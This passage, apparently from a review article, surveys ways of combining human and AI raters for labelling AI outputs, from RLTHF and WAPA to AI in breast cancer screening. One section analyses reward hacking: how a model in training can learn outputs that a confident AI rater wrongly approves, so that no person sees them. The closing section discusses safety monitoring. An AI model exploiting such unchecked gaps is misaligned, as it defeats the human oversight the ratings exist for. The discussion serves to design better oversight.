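Shi and colleagues tested another rule, based on the patterns that Xu's team had noticed. They wrote the patterns into a prompt and had GPT-5.4-mini read each question and decide whether a person or the AI should answer it. For example, questions that needed a simple web search went to people, and those that needed technical reasoning went to the AI.

The method averaged 1.1 points below GPT-5.4-mini alone, which was within the range of chance. It did better than the AI on the deceptive messages but 6.9 points worse on the cultural questions. Its choice of rater was also unstable. Adding worked examples to the prompt changed that choice on 20 of 54 logic puzzles, because the method described the same puzzles as mechanical work under one prompt and as formal reasoning under the other. A list of human strengths drawn up from one AI model and one set of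 tasks seems to be a poor guide for other models and tasks.

Trained rules did not do much better. The team used Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model whose internal workings they could read, and trained a procedure on 794 questions to predict when people would do better than the model. It sent 95.8% of the test questions to people. On FACTS Search, where Qwen was right only 7.9% of the time, the procedure reached 80.4% accuracy, the same as always asking people. It had learned that people were better on that dataset, but had not found the few questions on which they were worse. No trained method consistently beat the better single rater across datasets.

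Choosing between human and AI raters became less useful when the people had AI assistance. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, their majority's accuracy on the examples that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right, but this adds little because delegation already uses Sonnet's answer on most of those examples. Using Sonnet's answer can't make up for the lost corrections where Sonnet was wrong. The team did not assign people to the conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

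### Three measurements that explain the results

The first quantity that separates these studies is the accuracy gap between the raters, and the second is the overlap of their errors. Shi and colleagues give a formula that connects them. If people are right with probability *H* and the AI with probability *A*, then

share of examples that only people get right = *H* × (1 − *A*) − *C*.

Here *C* is how much more often people and the AI are both wrong than they would be if their errors were independent. For Xu's test, *H* × (1 − *A*) is 15.5% and *C* is 6.6%, which leaves the 8.9% that only people got right. For Shi's test with Sonnet, the figures are 21.7% and 9.0%, which leaves 12.7%. Shi's opportunity was larger because the accuracy gap was smaller, even though the errors overlapped more than in Xu's test.

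The third quantity is how well confidence identifies the examples people should rate. All three quantities vary between tasks in Shi's study, as the results with Sonnet and unassisted people show. The last column gives the change under the threshold rule compared with Sonnet alone.

| Task | People | Sonnet | People's accuracy where Sonnet is wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (FACTS Search) | 80.4% | 81.2% | 53% | +3.8 |
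| Cultural facts (CulturalBench) | 71.0% | 72.8% | 40% | +1.3 |
| Deceptive messages (Liar's Bench) | 46.9% | 46.6% | 28% | +1.1 |
| Unsafe robot tasks (SafeAgentBench) | 84.7% | 78.3% | 46% | +0.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 39.9% | 49.2% | 22% | −2.5 |
| Bias and fairness (Diff-Aware) | 37.9% | 84.5% | 44% | −3.4 |

On factual questions, people and Sonnet were about equally accurate, and people could correct half of Sonnet's errors, so delegation worked. They were also about equally accurate on deceptive messages, but there they tended to make the same mistakes. On the bias questions, Sonnet was so much more accurate that giving almost any example to people was likely to lower accuracy, although the size of the loss is uncertain with only 58 test examples.

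On the robot tasks, delegation gained almost nothing, even though people were more accurate than Sonnet overall and corrected nearly half of its errors. The confidence signal failed because Sonnet often approved the same unsafe task in all five runs. In 39 cases, people had correctly refused the task, but even the rule that compares agreement kept Sonnet's unanimous wrong answer. Giving every robot task to people would have been 5.8 points more accurate than delegating by threshold.

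FACTS Search also provides a nearly controlled test of how the accuracy gap between AI and people affects the gain from combining their answers, because the same people answered the same questions alongside two different AIs. With Sonnet, which was 0.8 points more accurate than the people, choosing the answer with more agreement raised accuracy by 4.6 points. With Gemini, which was 8.8 points more accurate, it raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

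A developer can fairly easily measure the accuracy gap and the overlap before choosing a design. This takes a few hundred examples that each have a human label, an AI label and a reliable reference label. If the human label is right and the AI label is wrong on 12% of 400 such examples, the margin of error on that figure is about three percentage points either way.

Mixing tasks makes the models' confidence look more informative and better calibrated than it is. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 across Shi's datasets, but part of that may come from higher confidence on easier datasets, as with GPT-5-mini. After correction on mixed data, the models' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 4 to 9 points over the whole collection, but by 14 to 18 points within individual datasets. A system that rates only one kind of output would face the larger error.

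## Preference labels and the models trained on them

Many training labels record which of two responses a person prefers. Human judgement is the standard for these labels, and an AI rater's label is a prediction of that judgement. Fact-checking is different because the truth doesn't depend on what people or the AI rater think, so both can be wrong.

People also disagree with one another. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while an AI that always picks A will agree with a random person 70% of the time. The AI would look like a better judge of people's preferences than another person, even though everyone reported their own preference correctly.

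This disagreement is useful in training. Developers often train a *reward model*, which scores each response, and treat the probability that people prefer response A to response B as 1/(1 + *e*^−*g*), where *g* is A's score minus B's. If 70% of people prefer A, *g* should be about 0.85. Labels from many different people would pull *g* towards that value, but labels from an AI that always picks the majority's favourite would keep pushing it higher, and the reward model would never learn that the choice was fairly close.

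The goal of collecting preference labels is a better trained model, and one human label can change how a reward model scores many similar pairs. If the human label is right by definition, delegating an example to a person corrects a label whenever the person disagrees with the AI. The set of examples that most improves the model may therefore differ from the set that corrects the most labels.

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) is about learning which comparisons should go to people and which to an AI. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) follow its approach of training a single model on human labels for the comparisons selected for people and AI labels for the rest.

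### How RLTHF finds labels the AI probably got wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a study led by Microsoft researchers, use a reward model to look for the AI's mistakes. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The method has five steps:

1. A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o labels every pair of responses, following a short description of the task.
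2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and then has it score the same pairs.
3. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the response the AI rejected from the score of the one it chose, and sorts the pairs by the result. A high value means that the label fits the pattern of the AI's other labels. A value near or below zero means that it doesn't.
4. People label pairs near the bottom of the list. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees with the AI's label, the procedure reverses the label without asking anyone.
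5. The human labels and the AI labels from higher up the list form a new training set, and the process repeats.

The sorted values fall steeply, level off and then fall steeply again. The two bends in this curve roughly separate the labels that are probably right, the doubtful ones in the middle and the ones that are probably wrong. The cut-off for automatic reversal is the negative of the value at the first bend, so if that value is +2, reversal starts at −2.

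Two settings control the new training set. The first is the number of times each human label appears, which is four by default so that the much more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. The second is the share of doubtful pairs left out. The developer leaves out many of them in early rounds and lets more back in as the labels improve.

The team ran the method on a random quarter of each dataset. People labelled 4% of that quarter per round, and the final reward model then labelled the whole dataset. In the main results, human labels covered 6% or 7% of the full dataset, which is about a quarter of the pairs the method ran on.

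### What RLTHF's labels did for the trained models

The team tested RLTHF on HH-RLHF, a set of 161,000 comparisons of chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a set of 93,000 comparisons of summaries. On new HH-RLHF pairs, GPT-4o was 74.7% accurate, while the reward model was 89.6% accurate with people labeling 6% of the data. On TL;DR, the corresponding figures were 78.8% and 88.0%, with people labeling 7%. Having people label a random 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs instead added only about one point.

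Correcting 6% of the labels could raise the accuracy of the whole HH-RLHF set by at most six percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward model generalizing from the corrections to pairs that no person had labelled.

The team then trained a small language model on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's responses to the same model's responses before DPO.

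| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after correction by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF did best on both datasets. With about 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so RLTHF's lead over the corrected human labels is only about two standard errors. These standard errors also leave out variation between training runs.

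The fourth row affects the rest of the study because the "human" labels in RLTHF came from there too. RLTHF collected no new human labels for the experiment. The team trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with the model's prediction (25% of labels on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR). They used the resulting labels as the correct answers throughout.

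After the labels were corrected, every "human" label agreed with one reward model. Another reward model can probably learn to match those labels more easily than the preferences of real people, so the accuracy figures are likely too high. According to the RLTHF paper, wrong human labels tend to be mixed in with the hard pairs that the method sends to people, and the method would spread those mistakes in later rounds. Correcting the labels in advance removed that problem from the test, but a developer who hires people to label pairs would still face it.

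More accurate labels also did not always produce a better model. RLTHF's labels were only about 90% accurate, but they produced a better model than the corrected human labels, which were 100% accurate by definition. The team attributes this to leaving out doubtful pairs, which gave the reward model cleaner data with more consistent labels.

How the developer uses human labels can matter as much as how many there are. In another test on HH-RLHF, which started from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of RLTHF raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the same number of human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful pairs, accuracy was 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels.

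### Whose preferences get the human labels

An AI may predict some people's preferences much better than others'. If a developer looks only at average accuracy, the people whose preferences the AI predicts badly can end up with a model trained on mistaken ideas of what they want. Ding and colleagues therefore choose both which person to ask and which pair to ask about.

Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), starts with an AI that gives a probability *p* that a particular person prefers the first response. Three other AI models make the same prediction, and *m* is their average. The expected error of the first AI's label is

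*m*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *m*)*p*².

This is the first AI's expected Brier score if the other models' average is right. If the first AI gives 90% for one pair and the others average 40%, its expected error is 0.49. If it gives 50% for a second pair, its expected error is 0.25 whatever the others give. WAPA would therefore send the first pair to a human before the second, whereas a confidence threshold would do the opposite. WAPA can find some confident mistakes that delegation by confidence misses, but not those that all four models share.

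WAPA then multiplies the expected error by a weight for the person. The weight is higher for people whose preferences the labels represent badly, and for any group the developer chooses to favour. In the main setting, a label for someone whose current labels score 77% counts about 1.6 times as much as one for someone at 87%. After each choice, WAPA updates that person's score and picks again. Ding and colleagues prove that choosing one at a time in this way maximises the total benefit as the models estimate it.

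The test of WAPA used synthetic people, each described by a short profile, and existing labels in place of human answers. The AI's labels alone scored about 82%, where 100% means every preference is known. Adding human labels on 20% of pairs raised the score to about 85% when the pairs were chosen at random, 86% to 87% when they were chosen by the AI's uncertainty, and 90% when they were chosen by WAPA.

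The team then trained models with DPO on each set of labels. WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement from replacing all the AI labels with correct ones. The strongest reported alternative recovered 50% to 59%, and choosing by uncertainty recovered 40% to 49%.

The benefit was smaller than these percentages suggest. WAPA led the strongest alternative by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on the underlying score. This implies that models trained on all-AI and all-correct labels probably differed by one or two points, even though the labels differed in quality by 18 points. One likely reason is that the AI labels were probabilities, so a low-confidence label did little damage when it was wrong.

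The choice of whom to favour had even less effect after training. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people, with no extra weight for those who were poorly represented, gave that tenth more than a third of the human labels and raised their label quality by 9 to 10 points. But models trained under four different weightings on two of the datasets differed by at most 0.13 points in any average score for people seen in training.

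Thirteen human raters ranked the trained models' responses by how well they suited each profile, without knowing which model wrote which response. WAPA's average rank of 2.30 was about the same as the 2.31 for all-correct labels, and better than the 2.75 for random selection. But the model trained on all-correct labels ranked first 38% of the time, against 27% for WAPA. The team describes this test, on 96 selected cases, as exploratory.

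### When human labels improved a reward model

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did include judgements from newly hired raters in its data. The team, from Skywork AI, collected 40 million existing preference pairs, many labelled by AI models, and looked for ways to remove or correct the bad ones.

Adding pairs that people had checked raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for pairs that AI models had checked. Giving the AI similar pairs with human labels before it checked each new one raised the score 0.9 points above plain AI checking. A developer can therefore get part of the benefit of human checking by using human labels to guide an AI, which can then check far more pairs than people could read.

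The human advantage depended heavily on how people worked:

| What people had when they labelled | Reward model score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what makes a good response | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants, under a strict procedure | 74.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The first gain was 0.4 points, which is too small to show that quick, unaided human labels helped. The best labels came from people who used AI tools but made the final decision themselves. Like any rater assistance, these tools may make people's mistakes more like the AI's.

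Liu and colleagues also found that the quality of the pairs mattered more than the quantity. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. All these scores measure the reward model, so they show that better labels improved it, but not how much better a chatbot trained with it would be.

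Like RLTHF, the Skywork method looks for a reward model's weaknesses, but it compares the reward model with human labels instead of AI labels. For each human-labelled pair that the reward model gets wrong, it fetches up to eight similar pairs for an AI to label. If the AI has a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, the reward model in RLTHF would learn the bias from the AI's labels and agree with them. The affected pairs would then stay near the top of the list, where people rarely look. In the Skywork method, the human labels would reveal the bias as long as some of them cover such pairs.

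### Can a model exploit the examples no person sees?

A model in training can learn to produce responses that a rater wrongly approves, a problem called *reward hacking*. Jain and colleagues expect hybrid labels to offer some protection, since a trick that fools the AI rater may not fool a person. They also suggest that people may be harder to exploit in general, but they test neither idea.

The argument is stronger for combining labels than for delegation. Suppose that one kind of bad response fools an AI rater 30% of the time and a person 10% of the time, independently. If both rate every response and the developer rewards only those that both approve, 3% of these bad responses earn a reward. If people instead rate only the responses the AI is unsure about, and the AI is confident whenever it is fooled, no person sees the responses that fool it and all 30% earn a reward. With a weighted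 vote, the share rewarded would usually fall between 3% and 30%, since a confident AI can outvote one person.

Training makes this worse because the model adapts to the AI rater. A confidence threshold that worked on the original responses may fail once the model has learned which responses the AI rater confidently approves. Those responses also no longer go to human raters, so the human labels wouldn't reveal the problem. Random audits would still catch some of them.

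The downstream results from RLTHF and WAPA don't settle the dispute. Both trained models with DPO on a fixed set of responses, so the models could not learn, by testing new responses on the raters, which ones the raters wrongly approve. RLTHF also checks very few of the labels it trusts most. Before the first round, people look at fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from the top of the list, to make sure that the AI has broadly understood the task.

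Liu and colleagues come closer with a test called *best-of-N*, in which a reward model picks the best of several responses. The more responses a flawed reward model has to choose from, the more chances it has to pick a bad one that happens to score well. Across five sets of difficult questions, their reward models kept making better choices as the number of responses grew, apart from one small model on one set. Style also affected the judgments of their 8-billion-parameter model much less than those of its predecessor. In the hardest condition of a test that varies the style of good and bad responses, the new model was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor.

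These results are encouraging for a reward model that learned mostly from pairs that no person checked during the project. But best-of-N only selects from responses that a model would produce anyway, while reinforcement learning can push the model towards unusual ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the human labels, because the new reward model had far more data of every kind.

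A direct test would be to train one model on a reward learned from AI labels and another on a reward learned from hybrid labels. People would judge new responses from both models at several points in training, including responses that would normally be left to the AI rater. If a model's reward kept rising while people's approval of those responses fell, the model would be exploiting differences between the reward and human judgment.

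### Bridgers and Steiner on the source of human values

Bridgers and colleagues claimed that humans are by definition the better judges of human values, and Jain and colleagues later said the same of human preferences. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, raised two objections to the original claim.

His first point was that people's answers don't directly reveal an underlying truth. People answer differently in different contexts, and someone asked to reflect on an answer may reject it, perhaps even in favour of an AI's answer. This would be a paradox if people were always accurate. His second point was that AI will become good enough to predict how people behave in new situations. That would be good news if anyone found a philosophically satisfying way to turn moral questions into questions about what people would do. But it would also mean that no safety plan could rely on AI being ignorant about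 people.

Bridgers replied by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy. People can be *empirically* inaccurate about their own values, for instance when they are rushed or have little reason to think carefully. She used *definitional* accuracy to mean that something is a human value only if people hold it, so an action that no one would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging it, can't be in line with human values.

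She agreed that simple preference judgements can be unreliable, and proposed better ways of consulting people. To write rules for an AI, for example, carefully chosen people could deliberate over a series of questions. The AI would turn their answers into draft rules and show what those rules would mean in practice. People would then criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said before.

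Steiner accepted that humans are the source of information about human values, but he thought trying to make people more accurate was "doomed" as a main plan. People are inconsistent even in neutral settings, and their conclusions can depend on what they happen to read or how someone frames an argument. Some may also regard their snap judgements as an important part of being human rather than as errors to remove. He wanted AI to learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. The AI could then consult its prediction of a human committee, which he thought would be harder to manipulate than a real one.

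Bridgers agreed that people could do less once checks had shown the AI's predictions to be accurate. But she wanted some checks to continue, because values change and because an AI that predicts people perfectly might still deceive them or behave differently once in use. She was also wary of "AI paternalism", in which the AI overrules people who disagree with it.

RLTHF's corrected labels are a small example of what Steiner proposed. RLTHF trained a reward model on inconsistent human judgements, then used it to change a quarter of them on HH-RLHF. Training on the corrected labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%. Bridgers's question of how anyone would know that the AI had learned the right values applies here too, because another AI judged the wins. Asking new people to compare a sample of the pairs whose labels were changed, without showing them either label, would show whether they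 agree with the reward model or with the original raters.

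## Evidence from working systems, chiefly breast cancer screening

Hospitals have tried both designs on real patients, most thoroughly in breast cancer screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If either sees something suspicious, radiologists usually discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Programmes can combine AI and human readings by replacing one radiologist with an AI, or delegate by using the AI's score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

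Screening also supplies reference labels that don't depend on a panel's opinion. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer. Women who aren't recalled don't get a biopsy, but some of the cancers that screening misses are diagnosed before the next appointment. Doctors call these *interval cancers*, and counting them takes about two years.

### An AI as one of two readers

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case with access to the AI's score and markings. Because every mammogram had all three readings, the team could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

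| First readers | Readings by radiologists | Mammograms flagged | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | About 111,000 | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | About 56,000 | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 0 | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | About 111,000 | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with half the readings and 4% fewer recalls. A flag from either reader was enough to start a discussion, which is a simpler rule than a weighted vote. This rule catches more rare failures but also raises more false alarms. The pair with the AI flagged 21% more mammograms than the two radiologists, but the discussions removed most of the false alarms. For every 100,000 women screened, the hospital would need 100,000 fewer readings and about 1,560 more discussions.

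Radiologists were less likely to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her mammogram. They recalled 87 of the 1,898 women in this group (5%), and 19 of those 87 had cancer (22%). When at least one radiologist had flagged the mammogram, they recalled 40% of the women, and 15% of those had cancer. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* likewise reports that cancer was more common among recalled women whom the AI had flagged. The radiologists therefore seem to have wanted stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI alone, perhaps because they knew that two colleagues had not flagged the mammogram. Some of the women they didn't recall may also have had cancer, but the study could not detect those cases.

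Each further human reading also added little. The AI and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, or one for every 3,700 human readings. With a second radiologist, they found another 8, or one for every 6,900. A health service may find that worthwhile, but few chatbot developers would pay for thousands of ratings to correct one label.

The results in the "AI alone" row still depend on human judgment, because radiologists decided whom to recall. The AI's maker, Lunit, reimbursed some of the hospital's costs.

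### An AI score that decides how many radiologists read

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) gives stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women in southwest Sweden. For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. For the other half, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

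Gommers, Hernström and colleagues later added the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026). Sensitivity in the table is the share of all known cancers that screening found.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
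| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, but the MASAI trial tested delegation and rater assistance together. Radiologists in the AI group could see the risk score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists switched these marks on at the end of a reading. They also had instructions to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously false.

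The assistance probably explains the extra cancers detected, since removing a second reader doesn't help anyone spot a tumour. A third group, with the same division of labour but with readers shown no scores or marks, would have separated the two effects.

Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and a high score marks a mammogram as more likely than most to contain cancer. The radiologists did not follow the scores automatically, and recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group.

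The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would miss more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI method would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method passed, but the result doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women.

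The higher sensitivity is harder to interpret. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Without the AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening or not at all.

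Sensitivity rises when screening finds a dangerous cancer early, which helps the patient, but also when it finds one that would never have harmed her, which leads to needless treatment. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet invaded surrounding tissue.

Radiologists may also have become better at using the AI. Among the first 80,000 women, screening with AI found 20% more cancers, which implies an increase of more than 50% among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned from experience and came to trust the AI more. Chance probably also contributed to such a large jump.

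### Radiologists who choose when to use the AI

The German study PRAIM was the largest of the three, following 461,818 women at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged them normal. The rest had neither a tag nor an alert.

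Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, which tested assistance that varied with the AI's confidence. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the software and 5.7 when neither did. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

Much of that difference comes from the adjustment. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. Some used it for mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software, which had better zoom, for the difficult ones. The AI group therefore had more easy mammograms, and its unadjusted detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000, compared with 6.0 without AI. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for how the AI tagged each mammogram and which radiologists read it. Several checks produced similar results, but a randomised trial would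 not have needed this adjustment.

The alerts offer more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their decisions on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, or most of the adjusted gain. This result also supports the advice to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

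PRAIM did not measure any saving in work. Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds over a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds over an untagged one, but the tagged ones may have been easier to read. The 56.7% reduction in reading that Eisemann and colleagues report is hypothetical. They calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, and found that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. This system would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms in the same way when cancers were more than twice as common among them. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

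### Thresholds that need resetting

All the AIs in these studies needed a threshold, and thresholds chosen using old data did not work exactly as expected. In MASAI, about a tenth of mammograms should have scored in the top group, but only 7.2% did. ScreenTrustCAD used a threshold meant to detect 2% more cancers, but the increase was larger.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar problem with Google's AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, replacing the second reader with the AI would have cut reading time by 32% and found 17.7% more cancers. When the researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to reset its threshold because the new mammograms differed too much from the old ones.

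Replacing one radiologist with an AI doesn't always find more cancers. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, an Australian study of past cases, doing so reduced readings by 41.4% and lowered recalls, but slightly fewer women had a cancer found at screening. The AI flagged some interval cancers that the radiologists had missed, but nobody could act on those flags, so a cancer that a recall might have revealed didn't count as found by the AI. This may explain part of the difference from ScreenTrustCAD, where the AI's flags led to discussions and recalls.

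### Choosing a reader or advising one

MASAI used fixed score bands to decide how many people read each mammogram. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) introduced CoDoC, which uses past cases with a known diagnosis to learn when to defer to clinicians. It compares how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each level of the AI's score, then sends new cases to clinicians at the levels where clinicians did better. The AI itself stays unchanged, as in two-stage deferral.

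On past mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with two readers and an arbiter, without missing more cancers. It also reduced clinicians' work by 66%. These results come from replaying old decisions in settings that Google DeepMind (2023) describes as hypothetical. They show that past records can contain enough information to choose a reader, but they don't show how clinicians would perform on the cases the system sent them.

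In an experiment on chest X-rays, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) compared choosing who reads each case with giving the reader the AI's advice. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses their data, which it describes as covering 227 radiologists and 324 patients. In one part of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of four conditions: with or without the AI's prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history.

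Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best system would give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, and would rarely show a radiologist the AI's prediction. Radiologists put too little weight on the prediction and treated it as independent of their own reading. A merging rule makes the second mistake when it counts correlated raters as independent votes. A developer can measure the correlation and correct the rule, which is easier than correcting every radiologist's judgement.

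People's response to advice also changes over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or started checking less carefully, and we can't tell which from agreement rates alone. If raters of AI outputs see the AI's labels, a developer should keep testing the raters on examples where the AI is known to be wrong.

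### A data company's account of its own pipeline

Scale, a large supplier of training data for AI models, has described how it combines human and AI raters when it produces expert-level reasoning problems. Two experts solve each problem independently and discuss any disagreement, then a person does a final check. Scale added an AI rater made up of three models to this process. Two of the models solve the problem separately and debate if they disagree with each other or with the expert's answer, and the third gives a verdict.

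Scale reports that the debate caught 82% of wrong answers in its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. Across its tests, the debate also increased the share of correct answers wrongly flagged by an average of 29 percentage points. Half the answers in these tests were wrong, so the tests understate the burden of false alarms in ordinary work. If 90 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a rater that caught 82% of them and wrongly flagged 29% of the rest would raise about 74 correct alarms and 264 false ones.

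In production, Scale put the AI rater just before the final human check, and the share of items that the final reviewer marked as wrong fell from 9% to 1%. This is encouraging, but actual errors may have fallen by less than these figures, because the reviewer may share some of the AI's blind spots or may have begun to rely on its check.

Scale also offered the debate to experts as help while they worked, without showing them the right answer. Only 15% of the experts engaged with it. Scale says 87% of those changed a wrong answer to the right one, but doesn't report how many changed a right answer to a wrong one.

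All these figures come from a Scale post promoting its own service. The post gives no figures for human hours, false alarms in production, or accuracy against independent experts. Like the triple reading in ScreenTrustCAD, the pipeline adds an AI to a full set of human ratings, so its purpose is to improve labels rather than reduce human work.

### What carries over to rating AI outputs

The two-stage rule from screening should suit safety monitoring, where failures are also rare and missing one can do far more harm than a false alarm. If either the person or the AI flagged an output, a small group would discuss it. The group should not know who raised the flag, because ScreenTrustCAD's radiologists readily dismissed flags that came only from the AI.

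If people investigated only flagged outputs, monitoring statistics, like those from screening, would leave out the failures that every rater missed. Screening programmes eventually learn about many of their missed cancers from interval cancers. A harmful chatbot response may never be noticed, so a developer needs random audits to estimate how many the raters missed.

The size of the gains is much less likely to carry over, because the human readers were specialists. ScreenTrustCAD's 11 radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience, and 11 of MASAI's 16 read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. Two radiologists together found about as many cancers as the AI alone in ScreenTrustCAD, whereas the online raters in Jain and colleagues' first wave did much worse than the AI. Screening is therefore a better guide to pairing an AI with trained specialists than with a crowd.

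Mammograms also change slowly, because the anatomy stays the same and a hospital may use the same machines for years. Even so, researchers had to reset a threshold when they moved an AI to new sites. A chatbot's outputs can change with every new version, and the AI rater can change too, so a developer would have to check the threshold far more often.

Finally, a model in training can learn to make the kinds of errors its raters miss, whereas the kinds of cancer an AI misses don't become more common as a result. MASAI could safely use low AI scores to leave most mammograms to one reader throughout the trial, but a similar rule for a model's outputs could stop working during a single training run.
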